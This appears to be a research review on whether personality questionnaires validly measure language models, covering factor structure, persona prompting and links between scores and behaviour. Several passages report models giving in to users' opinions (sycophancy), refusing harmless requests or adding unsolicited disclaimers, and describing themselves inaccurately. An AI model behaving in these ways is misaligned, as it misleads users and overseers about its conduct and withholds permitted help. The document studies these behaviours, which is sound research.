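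A model can portray someone consistently without portraying them accurately. A correlation of 0.90 shows that the model gives the gardener in the biography a similar level of extraversion on both tests, but real gardeners may be different, and the biography has no true extraversion score to check against. Comparisons with actual people are more informative. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had the models predict those people's answers on nine other psychological scales. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely resembled those in the human answers.

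Reliability also depends on what makes the answers vary. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports average alphas between 0.79 and 0.86 for the Big Five Inventory when models play personas, about the same as for people. When the researchers varied parameter settings instead, GPT-4o mini's answers hardly changed and its alpha was about zero. In Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment, the same model's alphas on the IPIP-NEO were between 0.90 and 0.95. The inventories and versions may differ, but the larger difference is that Serapio-García and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini many characters to play and the parameter experiment did not.

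### How factor analysis works

Two inventories can agree about a trait even if the items within each one don't divide into five traits as they do in people. Researchers check this with factor analysis, the technique that produced the Big Five. They start with a table of answers that has one row per respondent and one column per item, and calculate how strongly each pair of items correlates. They then look for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced those correlations. With standardised answers, the model is

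$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{j1} f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2} f_{i2} + \dots + \lambda_{jG} f_{iG} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ig}$ is respondent $i$'s level on factor $g$, the loading $\lambda_{jg}$ measures how strongly item $j$ reflects that factor, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the answer. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two items is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For example, if "Start conversations" has a loading of 0.8 on extraversion, "Have little to say" has a loading of −0.7, and the two items share no other factor, their correlation should be 0.8 × −0.7 = −0.56.

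Many sets of loadings can fit the same correlations equally well. Researchers therefore rotate the solution, choosing the set in which each item loads strongly on as few factors as possible, and name each factor after the items that load on it. The invented loadings below show what they might find in three populations.

| Item | People: extraversion | People: neuroticism | Respondents who differ only in wanting to look good | Respondents who differ only in agreeing |
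|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start conversations | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Have little to say | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Worry about things | 0 | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Am relaxed most of the time | 0 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

Describing people's answers takes two factors, because how sociable people are reveals little about how much they worry. One factor is enough for respondents who want to look good, with desirable items loading on it with one sign and undesirable items with the other. One factor is also enough for respondents who differ in how readily they agree, and every item then loads with the same sign.

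Exploratory factor analysis estimates all the loadings from the data. Confirmatory factor analysis fixes the expected pattern in advance, for example by allowing extraversion items to load only on extraversion, and tests how well that pattern reproduces the observed correlations. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is near 0 when the pattern fits no better than assuming the items are unrelated and 1 when the misfit is no larger than expected by chance. Researchers usually look for at least 0.95.

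### Missing factors

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, by Sühr, Dorner, Samadi and Kelava, applied both kinds of analysis to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The models are old because the preprint dates from 2023, although the conference version appeared in November 2025.

The researchers first measured agreement with opposite items, using a 50-item Big Five test and answers from about a million people online. For each respondent they took the average score on forward-keyed items and subtracted the average on reverse-keyed items, after turning the latter round. The result should be about zero, as it was for people on average. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models. With the raw means $F$ and $R$ of the two kinds of item, the measure is

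$$a = F - (6 - R) = F + R - 6$$

which is exactly twice the bias that Meyer and colleagues later estimated from half the sum of the means. GPT-4's bias was thus about 0.3 points, more than that of 89 per cent of people but still within the human range.

For the factor analysis, each model answered the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 personas. The items did not separate into five groups for any model. GPT-4 showed some of the expected contrast between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed much less. The next table gives the fit of three confirmatory factor models. The ranges cover two ways of giving the test, with each item in a fresh prompt or with all earlier answers in view.

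| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor for a trait | CFI, three facets for a trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85–0.94 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.29–0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.39 | 0.24–0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.53–0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

A single-factor model fits Llama 2's answers poorly, even though their alpha is as high as 0.94, which would normally count as excellent. Alpha measures the reliability of a trait score only if one trait makes the items vary together, so Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should check the model's fit before interpreting alpha.

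GPT-4's results are closer to people's than the paper's conclusion suggests. People also fall short of 0.95 in every column, and with one factor per trait, the fit for GPT-4 is almost as good as for people. The gap is clearest with three facets, where the human fit improves and GPT-4's gets worse. GPT-4's drop is odd because a statistical model that allows the facets of a trait to correlate contains the one-factor model as a special case, so it should fit at least about as well. The researchers may have treated the facets as independent, in which case GPT-4's poor fit would mean only that its facets are closely related. The human figure for all five traits also comes from a different questionnaire.

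Other results support the conclusion better. Adding a factor for acquiescence brought the human data to an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit, but the same analysis produced no solution for the language models. The models' factor loadings also looked different from the human ones. However, 100 sets of answers are few for a factor analysis of 60 items, and with so few, noise can obscure a real structure.

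Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and models, but they did not get as far as the formal test of whether the loadings are equal in both groups. That test makes sense only if the expected pattern fits each group separately.

### Conflicting results from larger models

Serapio-García and colleagues tried factor analysis as an exploration, although they considered it inappropriate for their data, partly because they had duplicated the same biographies so many times. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72 per cent of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the factor expected from research on humans. In Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45 per cent did.

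The best models therefore reproduced the human structure only in part. For GPT-4o, openness scores correlated at 0.90 with the corresponding factor, but extraversion scores at only 0.41. For Flan-PaLM 540B, the weak trait was neuroticism, at 0.38, so the ordinary neuroticism score shared only about 14 per cent of its variance (0.38 squared) with its factor. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the PaLM models may simulate people better than the models they tested, or that the longer inventory may work better than the BFI-2.

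*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), by Peereboom and colleagues, is more pessimistic. It describes the factors behind models' answers as "widely arbitrary and vastly different to humans", and warns researchers against studying effects that exist only in the scores. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports both this view and Serapio-García and colleagues' finding of a "psychometrically valid synthetic personality". Both can be true, because a model can rank characters consistently on each trait while its answers to individual items group together in unusual ways.

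Some researchers think factor analysis sets the wrong standard. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests reject today's simulations too early because they can't detect gradual improvement. In their experiments, more detailed personas produced better simulations, with diminishing gains. Detail plausibly matters, since a biography about gardening gives a model little basis for 60 distinct answers. A graded measure is also better for tracking progress, but improvement doesn't make the current scores interpretable. If a model's answers to the extraversion items reflect a mixture of three traits, their average doesn't measure extraversion, even if earlier models' answers were more mixed.

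*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) instead explicitly aims to reproduce the human structure. The researchers replace the written persona with continuous variables trained to match human factor scores. They then judge the simulated population by its factor structure and by how its traits relate to other measures. This could produce more realistic survey respondents, but it would reveal nothing about the untrained model's own traits, because the researchers deliberately built in the human pattern.

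### Items that assume a body or a social life

The items may be part of the problem. An inventory has content validity if its items are relevant to the trait and suit the people who answer them, and researchers usually ask experts to judge this. Zierahn and colleagues mention the item about leaving belongings around and "I am the life of the party", both of which assume a life that a language model doesn't have.

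A truthful answer to an item that presupposes a human life can produce a misleading score. A system without belongings could correctly rate "I leave my belongings around" as "Very Inaccurate". That item is reverse-keyed for conscientiousness, so the answer earns 5 points and makes the system look tidy. It could also truthfully deny being the life of the party, which earns 1 point for extraversion and makes it look withdrawn. If it denied every item that presupposes a human life, it would also appear biased towards disagreement, even though each answer was accurate.

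Persona prompts avoid this difficulty, since a fictional truck driver can have belongings and go to parties. This may be one reason the evidence for validity is strongest when models answer as personas, though those answers describe the persona rather than the model.

The alternative is to rewrite the items. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn and colleagues assessed the content of five candidate inventories. They found that the original items, written for humans, did not reach a sufficient standard for language models, but that items adapted for models could. Suitable content is necessary for valid measurement but does not guarantee it, because an item can make sense for a chatbot without measuring a trait in it.

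### The Big Five across 244 models

The researchers then gave the best of the five inventories to 244 models from 49 families. This design avoids the actor objection, because each model is a separate respondent. It also tests whether models differ in personality, which persona experiments within one model cannot show.

How to interpret the 3 per cent of score variance that lies between models depends on what makes up the other 97 per cent. Suppose that models share a typical profile of 4.2 on openness, 4.3 on conscientiousness, 3.6 on extraversion, 4.4 on agreeableness and 1.8 on neuroticism. The variance between these five averages is 0.94. If models differ from one another on each trait with a standard deviation of 0.17, those differences make up 3 per cent of the combined variance, even if they are perfectly reliable. If the other 97 per cent is instead variation in one model's answers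 to the same questions, a single score is almost no help in identifying the model that produced it. The models are much alike in both cases, but only in the second would telling them apart require a great deal of averaging.

The five-factor structure did not appear either. Four of the Big Five merged into one dimension, with correlations of at least 0.92, whereas in people the Big Five correlate only weakly. Two traits that correlate at 0.92 share about 85 per cent of their variance, so measuring the second adds little information.

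Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggest a possible reason why traits correlate across models. Zierahn and colleagues found that alignment training, which makes a model more helpful and less harmful, systematically moved scores towards socially desirable traits. Serapio-García and colleagues found the same shift in Llama 2 and Mixtral, whose instruction-tuned versions scored higher on the four desirable traits and lower on neuroticism. If training moves scores on several traits together, and some models have had more of it than others, the traits will correlate across models.

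An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Half of the models are base models that average 3.0 on both agreeableness and conscientiousness, and half are instruction-tuned models that average 4.2 on both. Within each half, the two traits are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap between the halves contributes a variance of 0.6² = 0.36, and the differences within them contribute 0.2² = 0.04. Across all the models, the correlation between the traits is

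$$r = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.04} = 0.90$$

although agreeableness says nothing about conscientiousness among models of the same kind. A researcher who wants to know whether instruction-tuned assistants have five separate traits would need to analyse them on their own.

Models' answers can have structure even when the human factors are absent. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unsolicited disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers yielded five factors that replicated well. Tucker's coefficient, which compares two sets of loadings and equals 1 when their patterns are identical, was at least 0.957. The five factors differ from the Big Five and may reflect how models have learned to talk about themselves.

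### What counts as one respondent

When researchers give a questionnaire to a language model, they have to decide what counts as one respondent, which is obvious with people. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is an individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws a different individual. Researchers have worked with at least three answers to this question.

| One respondent is | Source of variation | What the correlations describe | Example |
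|---|---|---|---|
| a model | different models | how traits go together across models | Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models |
| a persona | descriptions given to one model | how that model portrays people | Serapio-García and colleagues' 1,250 profiles |
| a conversation | earlier text in one model's context | how its answers drift together | Sühr and colleagues' preset first answers |

In the last of these experiments, the researchers used no personas. Without them, the model gave the same answer to most items every time, even with the randomness turned up. To create variation, the researchers fixed its answer to the first BFI-2 item at one of the five options and let it answer the other 59 in the same conversation. Llama 2's answers then had roughly two dimensions instead of five.

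These choices can produce different structures from the same model, and none of them has to match the human one. Faster typists, for example, tend to make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they are more skilled, but a given typist makes more mistakes when speeding up. Similarly, agreeableness and conscientiousness could rise together across models because of alignment training, but remain separate across the personas that one model plays.

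Whether the model or the persona is treated as the respondent also affects what counts as inconsistency. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues list six features of human traits: they are internal, stable over time, consistent across situations, different between individuals, relevant to behaviour, and useful as descriptions. They conclude that language models don't fully satisfy any of them. Part of their evidence against consistency is that models change their answers to suit an assigned persona or gradually adapt to the person they are talking to. Both changes count as inconsistency if the model is the respondent, but if the persona is, only the gradual adaptation does, because a new persona is a different respondent.

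Which view is correct depends on the purpose. A company choosing between two assistants needs to know how the models differ, so the models must be the respondents, and each should answer under the instructions it will have in use. A social scientist simulating a survey needs personas that vary as people do. Someone who talks to one chatbot for months needs to know how much its manner changes between conversations, which a correlation of 0.90 across personas such as gardeners and truck drivers doesn't measure.

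## Whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does

Two questionnaires may give a model similar scores just because both have it rate similar statements. Comparing the model's scores with its behaviour avoids this problem, because tasks such as playing a card game or writing a letter of recommendation have no rating scale and share few words with the questionnaire. Predicting behaviour is therefore the hardest test of a score. It also matters most in practice, because a company that chooses an assistant for its high agreeableness score expects it to treat customers agreeably.

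### How well scores predict behaviour in people

Even in people, personality scores only weakly predict any single act. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, cites research on humans in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, while a stated intention correlates at about 0.47 with the behaviour it concerns. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in behaviour that each accounts for, about 4 per cent for traits and 22 per cent for intentions.

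Traits do better over long periods. The Big Five help to predict mortality, divorce and occupational attainment, as *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out. Such outcomes depend on a great many acts, and the accidents that affect each one partly cancel out. If a trait correlates at $r$ with each of $n$ acts, and the acts correlate at $\rho$ with one another, the trait's correlation with their average is

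$$r_n = r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

With $r = 0.20$ and $\rho = 0.10$, the correlation rises from 0.20 for one act to about 0.53 for the average of twenty.

A model's score can therefore predict a single choice poorly and still measure something. A fair test needs either many observations of behaviour or questions about the specific act. It also needs about 194 independent respondents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. The main studies of language models have used between 11 and 25.

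### Card games and moral dilemmas

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. They then adapted four kinds of task from psychology.

| Behaviour | What the model has to do | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards bring rewards and bad ones bring penalties | The number of cards |
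| Implicit bias | Match names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | The strength of the preference for one group |
| Honesty | Answer factual questions, half of which mention invented things, and state its confidence twice | How well confidence matches accuracy, and how well the two confidence ratings match |
| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer again after reading a user's opposite opinion | How often it switches to the user's side |

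Human research suggests a direction for many of the links between traits and tasks. For example, people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks, and agreeable people conform more. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant. Chance alone should make about 5 per cent significant, so the models' questionnaire answers and behaviour may be somewhat related. But only 52 per cent of the significant links ran in the human direction, and chance would give 50 per cent, so a researcher could not have used the human findings to predict which way a model's behaviour would go.

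Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance. One such result among twelve models is weak evidence, because if each model had a 5 per cent chance of achieving it by luck, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one did.

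The negative results from the analysis of each model are less decisive because it compared the model only with itself. Every model answered under 27 settings, which combined three general system prompts, three levels of randomness and three repetitions. The researchers then checked, for example, whether a model gave in to users more often under the settings in which it rated itself more agreeable. A stable trait should hardly change between such settings, so the analysis reveals little about whether an agreeable model gives in more than a disagreeable one, which a buyer would want to know.

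Han and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem by deliberately changing the trait. They gave the models an agreeable persona, then tried to infer whether it was present from the models' self-rated agreeableness and their sycophancy. With one version of the persona, a one-standard-deviation increase in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by $e^{3.95}$, or about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by $e^{0.03}$, or about 1.03. Across all three versions, the highest figure for sycophancy was about 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the models' self-descriptions but had no significant effect on how many cards they turned over.

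### Reference letters, housing and advice

Jung and colleagues checked the questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality from their reversal test against how models handled requests more typical of chatbot use than card games. Sixteen models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to American cities, and advised people with moral dilemmas. The researchers counted gender-stereotyped words in the letters and compared the social and economic conditions of the recommended neighbourhoods. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the advice upheld values such as care and respect for authority.

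Scores on different questionnaires correlated much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But the correlations between the scores and the models' behaviour were either weakly positive or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet it used many words about warmth and community in letters for women, a pattern that can hurt candidates for senior jobs. Within several model families, the larger models scored lower on racism but recommended neighbourhoods more unequally.

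Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. This would explain how a model could reject sexist opinions and still write stereotyped letters. With 16 models, sample correlations between about −0.50 and +0.50 can easily occur even if the true correlation is zero. The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence that low scores indicate bad behaviour, and the encouraging correlation of 0.47 between the two questionnaires is almost as uncertain.

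The letters also differ in content from the sexism items, which could by itself explain a mismatch between the two. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) keeps the content closer by comparing a model's rating of a statement with its choices in situations derived from that same statement. The relationship was still inconsistent within individual models, and for several traits it was negative. The researchers interpret the negative results as a sign that the ratings predict little, not as a stable inverse relationship.

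### Asking about the act itself

Since broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people, Kocielnik and colleagues compared the Big Five with questions about the act itself. They used the Theory of Planned Behaviour, in which a person's intention depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have. For example, they named the card game and asked whether the model intended to "flip cards carefully".

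Eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, did the same four kinds of task. For each task the researchers wrote two versions of the questionnaire, each about a different policy, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain. With 27 settings and two policies, each model produced 54 pairs of answers and behaviour per task. The researchers scored how well the behaviour fitted the policy in the questionnaire and correlated this score with the model's ratings. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in one condition and in separate conversations in the other.

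| Task | The two policies | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Match confidence to accuracy; keep confidence stable | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Judge independently; defer when uncertain | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | Avoid losses; seek gains | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Categorise without bias; go by quick intuition | −0.59 | −0.66 |

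When models answered the questions and did the tasks in the same conversation, the correlations between their answers and their behaviour averaged +0.40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, close to the human 0.47. The honesty questions were about attitude, and the others were about intention. No Big Five trait had an average correlation above 0.07 with behaviour on any of these tasks. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a model's behaviour, three were significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

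The resemblance to the human figure is misleading, because the human correlation compares different people, while this one compares a model with itself under two questionnaires. Suppose that switching the policy moves both the ratings and the behaviour by $d$ standard deviations, and that the two are unrelated as long as the policy stays the same. Their overall correlation is then

$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1+d^2/4}$$

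which is 0.50 when $d = 2$. The data for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias do form two separate clusters, one for each policy. Only in the card game did a model's behaviour also vary smoothly with its ratings under a single policy. The 0.40 thus mostly shows that ratings and behaviour both respond to the policy described in the questionnaire.

The Big Five result needs similar caution. When a model took the questionnaire twice under matching settings, its openness scores correlated at only 0.01, so the small differences between settings were noise and couldn't predict behaviour. Personas raised the correlation for openness to 0.61, so noise could no longer explain a failure to predict, but the scores still didn't predict behaviour within a model.

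Comparisons between models gave a few hints that questionnaire scores are related to behavior. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic turned over fewer cards on average, as theory predicts. But models that rated themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the human pattern. Neither result is firm, because there were only 11 models and eight such comparisons.

### How earlier answers create agreement

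The models' sycophancy depended heavily on what else was in the conversation. They almost never gave in to the user after the questionnaire about judging independently, but they gave in 43 per cent of the time after the one about deferring when uncertain, and 55 per cent of the time with no questionnaire in view. Their ratings were nevertheless fairly similar in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.59.

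In a shared conversation, the model's questionnaire answers are part of the text it continues. If they strongly endorse independent judgement, an independent reply is a natural continuation. The description of the policy may also work as a mild instruction, even though nobody tells the model to follow it. The experiment doesn't separate these two influences, but a researcher could do so by showing a model the same questions with another model's answers filled in.

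Even with a Big Five questionnaire in the conversation, which mentions neither users nor cards, the models gave in to pressure 17 per cent of the time instead of 55, and turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. A safety tester who puts the questionnaire and the task in one conversation could therefore conclude that a model resists pressure, when it would usually give in to people who hadn't given it a questionnaire first.

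In separate conversations, the honesty result mostly held, but the correlation, which averaged 0.53, varied widely between models. It was at least 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, and no higher than 0.15 for seven others. The two honesty policies also aren't opposites, which makes it harder to rule out that the result reflects how a model uses the rating scale. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the one model that stood out in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from +0.72 to −0.14.

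Implicit bias was the most stable behaviour, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two conditions. The scoring offers a simple explanation for its negative correlations. Suppose a model rates the unbiased policy 6 out of 7 and the intuitive policy 3, but pairs names and words in the same stereotyped way both times. Its behaviour fits the intuitive policy well and the unbiased policy badly, so the higher rating goes with the poorer fit, and the correlation is negative even though the intention had no effect on the bias. Kocielnik and colleagues instead interpreted the negative correlations as a sign that models with stronger intentions to be unbiased produce more stereotyped answers, as some people do when they try to suppress a prejudice. But when they compared changes in the ratings with changes in the bias itself, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.16. The safer conclusion is that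 the models endorse fairness but still show the same biased associations.

The researchers also had the models answer as 30 described personas. This made the self-ratings more repeatable from one conversation to the next, but no model that had lost its correlation in separate conversations regained it.

### Questions written for language models

A defender of self-report could still attribute poor predictions to the use of human trait terms. Models differ in how often they refuse requests or add disclaimers, but they may not differ in sociability or tidiness. A questionnaire about parties and belongings would then miss the ways models vary, even if models could describe themselves accurately.

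Contreras tested this defence with the 300 items about model behaviour described earlier. The five factors in the 25 models' answers were responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. To observe behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collected five replies to each from every model, for a total of 2,500. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the same five factors, and three language models rated all 2,500.

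The table gives correlations across the 25 models. The last column shows how reliable the human ratings were after Contreras averaged them for each model.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
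| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| *Average* | *0.09* | *0.13* | *0.51* | |

Models' self-reports had little relation to how people rated their replies. Guardedness shows this most clearly. People and model judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' descriptions of themselves were unrelated to either set of ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, and people rated it as far more guarded.

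Here the items and the ratings covered the same behaviours, which Contreras had taken from research on language models. The gap therefore can't come only from a mismatch between human traits and model behaviour. It may also arise because models behave differently when answering on a rating scale than in open conversation, or because twenty requests gave them too few chances to show some of the behaviours.

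Verbosity was the partial exception. Models' self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.40 with human ratings of verbosity and at 0.35 with how often a model offered further help, but at only 0.12 with the number of words in the replies. The self-reports may therefore reflect how much a model adds without being asked more than how long its answers are.

### What noisy ratings and 25 models can rule out

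Unreliable ratings make any relationship look weaker than it is. Individual raters often disagreed about a reply, and although each model's average drew on a median of 37 ratings, the averages were still imprecise. If the true correlation is $r$, a researcher can expect to observe

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R_{\text{self}}\,R_{\text{human}}}$$

where $R_{\text{self}}$ and $R_{\text{human}}$ are the reliabilities of the self-reports and the human ratings. The square root was between 0.55 and 0.78 for the five factors, so even perfect self-knowledge would have produced correlations of only that size. The observed average of 0.09 is far below this limit.

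Contreras's results rule out a strong average relationship, but not one as weak as that between a human trait and a single act. A true correlation of 0.20, for example, would appear as about 0.13, which is within the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average (−0.07 to 0.18). Such a weak relationship would still be disappointing, because the items described the same behaviours that people rated, and the ratings covered many replies.

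The figures for single factors are even less certain. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Several of the 25 models also come from the same developer, which makes the effective sample smaller.

### When another model is the judge

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models to rate behaviour instead. On responsiveness, a broad measure of being a good assistant, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. Relying on the model judges alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the self-reports were valid.

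One possible reason is that models learn similar ideas of how a good assistant sounds. A judge may then favor the manner that other models have learned to claim for themselves, whether or not people find the replies helpful. Contreras didn't let judges rate models made by their own developer, and the link remained after he accounted for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Adding more judges wouldn't solve the problem if they all share this preference.

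The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Contreras did not correct for comparing several factors. The data also fit a single underlying quality that people, judges and self-reports all measure with different amounts of error. Under either explanation, agreement between a model's self-report and another model's rating can't replace a check against human judgement.

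### Prompts that change both the score and the text

Serapio-García and colleagues found a much stronger link between questionnaire scores and behaviour. They had four models, including GPT-4o, write social media posts under each of the 2,250 prompts they had used to set a persona's traits at nine levels. A program that estimates personality from text then rated the posts. The ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at an average of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in people. When prompted for extreme neuroticism, Flan-PaLM 540B often used words such as "hate", "depressed" and "nervous" in its posts.

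Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire accurately predicts personality in later tasks. But the same prompt produced both the score and the post, and this alone could explain the correlation. Suppose the level set in the prompt correlates at 0.90 with the questionnaire score and at 0.75 with the rating of the posts, which is about the average that the researchers observed. If the score and the posts have no other connection, they will still correlate at

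$$0.90 \times 0.75 \approx 0.68$$

almost exactly the reported figure. A thermostat can control both a heater and a display in the same way, so that the two always agree, but the display's reading is no guide to the room once someone disconnects the thermostat.

The experiment shows that a personality prompt can control what a model writes. To find out whether an unprompted model's score predicts its behaviour, a researcher would have to remove the personality adjectives and test whether models with higher default agreeableness scores also write more agreeable posts.

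The strong effect of personas on posts seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that personas hardly changed sycophancy or risk-taking, but differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. In a post, the model can use its persona's vocabulary, which the program then rates. In the card game, the model only chooses a number. For the moral dilemmas, the word "agreeable" doesn't determine whether someone should change their mind. A persona may therefore reliably change a model's tone without changing many of its decisions.

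## Better ways to measure a model's dispositions

Because self-ratings predict little of what models do, researchers have looked for other ways to measure a model's dispositions. This report has already described two of them, forced choice between equally flattering statements and items about behaviours specific to language models. Other methods use the model's decisions in described situations, a judge's reading of its writing, users' impressions, thousands of simple word ratings, or the model's internal activity.

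### Scenario questions

Lee and colleagues built TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions in which a model recommends what someone should do instead of describing itself. They used GPT-4 to expand 71 items from the Big Five Inventory and a Dark Triad questionnaire into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to "I prefer sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones". For each description, they drew 20 situations at random from a large database of common-sense knowledge, and GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and wrote a question about each. Each question has two options typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it.

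In one extraversion question, the user takes walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. The model can recommend walking alone, keeping the walks social, finding a quiet hobby, or inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class. The trait score is the percentage of questions on which the model prefers a "high" option. In a sample of 200 items, two psychologists distinguished the high options from the low ones with 97.5 per cent accuracy.

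None of TRAIT's answer options expresses agreement, so a model can't raise its score by agreeing with everything. When the eight models tested replied in free text, they refused only 3 per cent of TRAIT's questions, compared with 54 per cent of the Big Five Inventory's. Option order also seems to affect TRAIT answers less, but part of that improvement comes from how changes are counted. A TRAIT answer counts as changed only if it moves between high and low, so random answers would change half the time, compared with 80 per cent of the time on a five-point scale.

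| Test | Answers changed by a new option order | Changes if answers were random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 62.0% | 80% | 0.78 |
| IPIP-NEO | 62.3% | 80% | 0.78 |
| Yes-or-no personality test | 36.7% | 50% | 0.73 |
| TRAIT | 33.5% | 50% | 0.67 |

Relative to chance, TRAIT does only modestly better than the inventories, and a plain yes-or-no self-report does almost as well as TRAIT. Rewording the questions changed 24.5 per cent of the answers on TRAIT and 22.9 per cent on the Big Five Inventory, so TRAIT's scenarios did not make answers more consistent across rewordings.

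The answers also depend heavily on the situation. For 53 per cent of the extraversion descriptions, models' answers split three to two across the five scenarios, compared with the 62.5 per cent expected from coin tosses. Lee and colleagues reply that people also behave differently in different situations. An average over hundreds of scenarios can still be reliable, though an average over only a handful would reveal little.

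A larger problem is that a model can choose the same option because it is good advice or because it fits the model's personality. Someone who walks to clear their mind probably should walk alone, and a model that says so loses a point on extraversion. This may help explain why models with alignment training scored lower than base models on extraversion (33 against 47) and openness (56 against 68). Serapio-García and colleagues used a questionnaire and found the opposite for Llama 2 and Mixtral. The two studies tested different models, but their conflicting results are a reason to check scores from either one against free conversation, which TRAIT does not cover.

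### Why tasks have position biases too

Scenario questions still end in a list of lettered options, so a preference for a particular letter or position can bias the answers, as it can on a questionnaire. Lee and colleagues therefore present each question with its options in two orders, high-low-high-low and low-high-low-high, and average each option's probability across the two.

Averaging a model's answer probabilities over the original and reversed option orders stops a preference for "A" from favouring either end of the trait, but it can leave very little information to score. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.90 regardless of the text beside it. After averaging, the two options that appeared at "A" are almost tied, and small differences within the remaining 10 per cent of probability determine the answer. The resulting score looks as firm as one from a model with strong preferences.

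Behavioural tasks have the same weakness when the telling choice always carries the same label. Suppose a model would choose the riskier of two lotteries at a rate $r$, but on a random fraction $w$ of problems it simply picks "B". If B is the riskier lottery on a share $q$ of the problems, the model's observed rate of risky choices is

$$(1-w)\,r + wq$$

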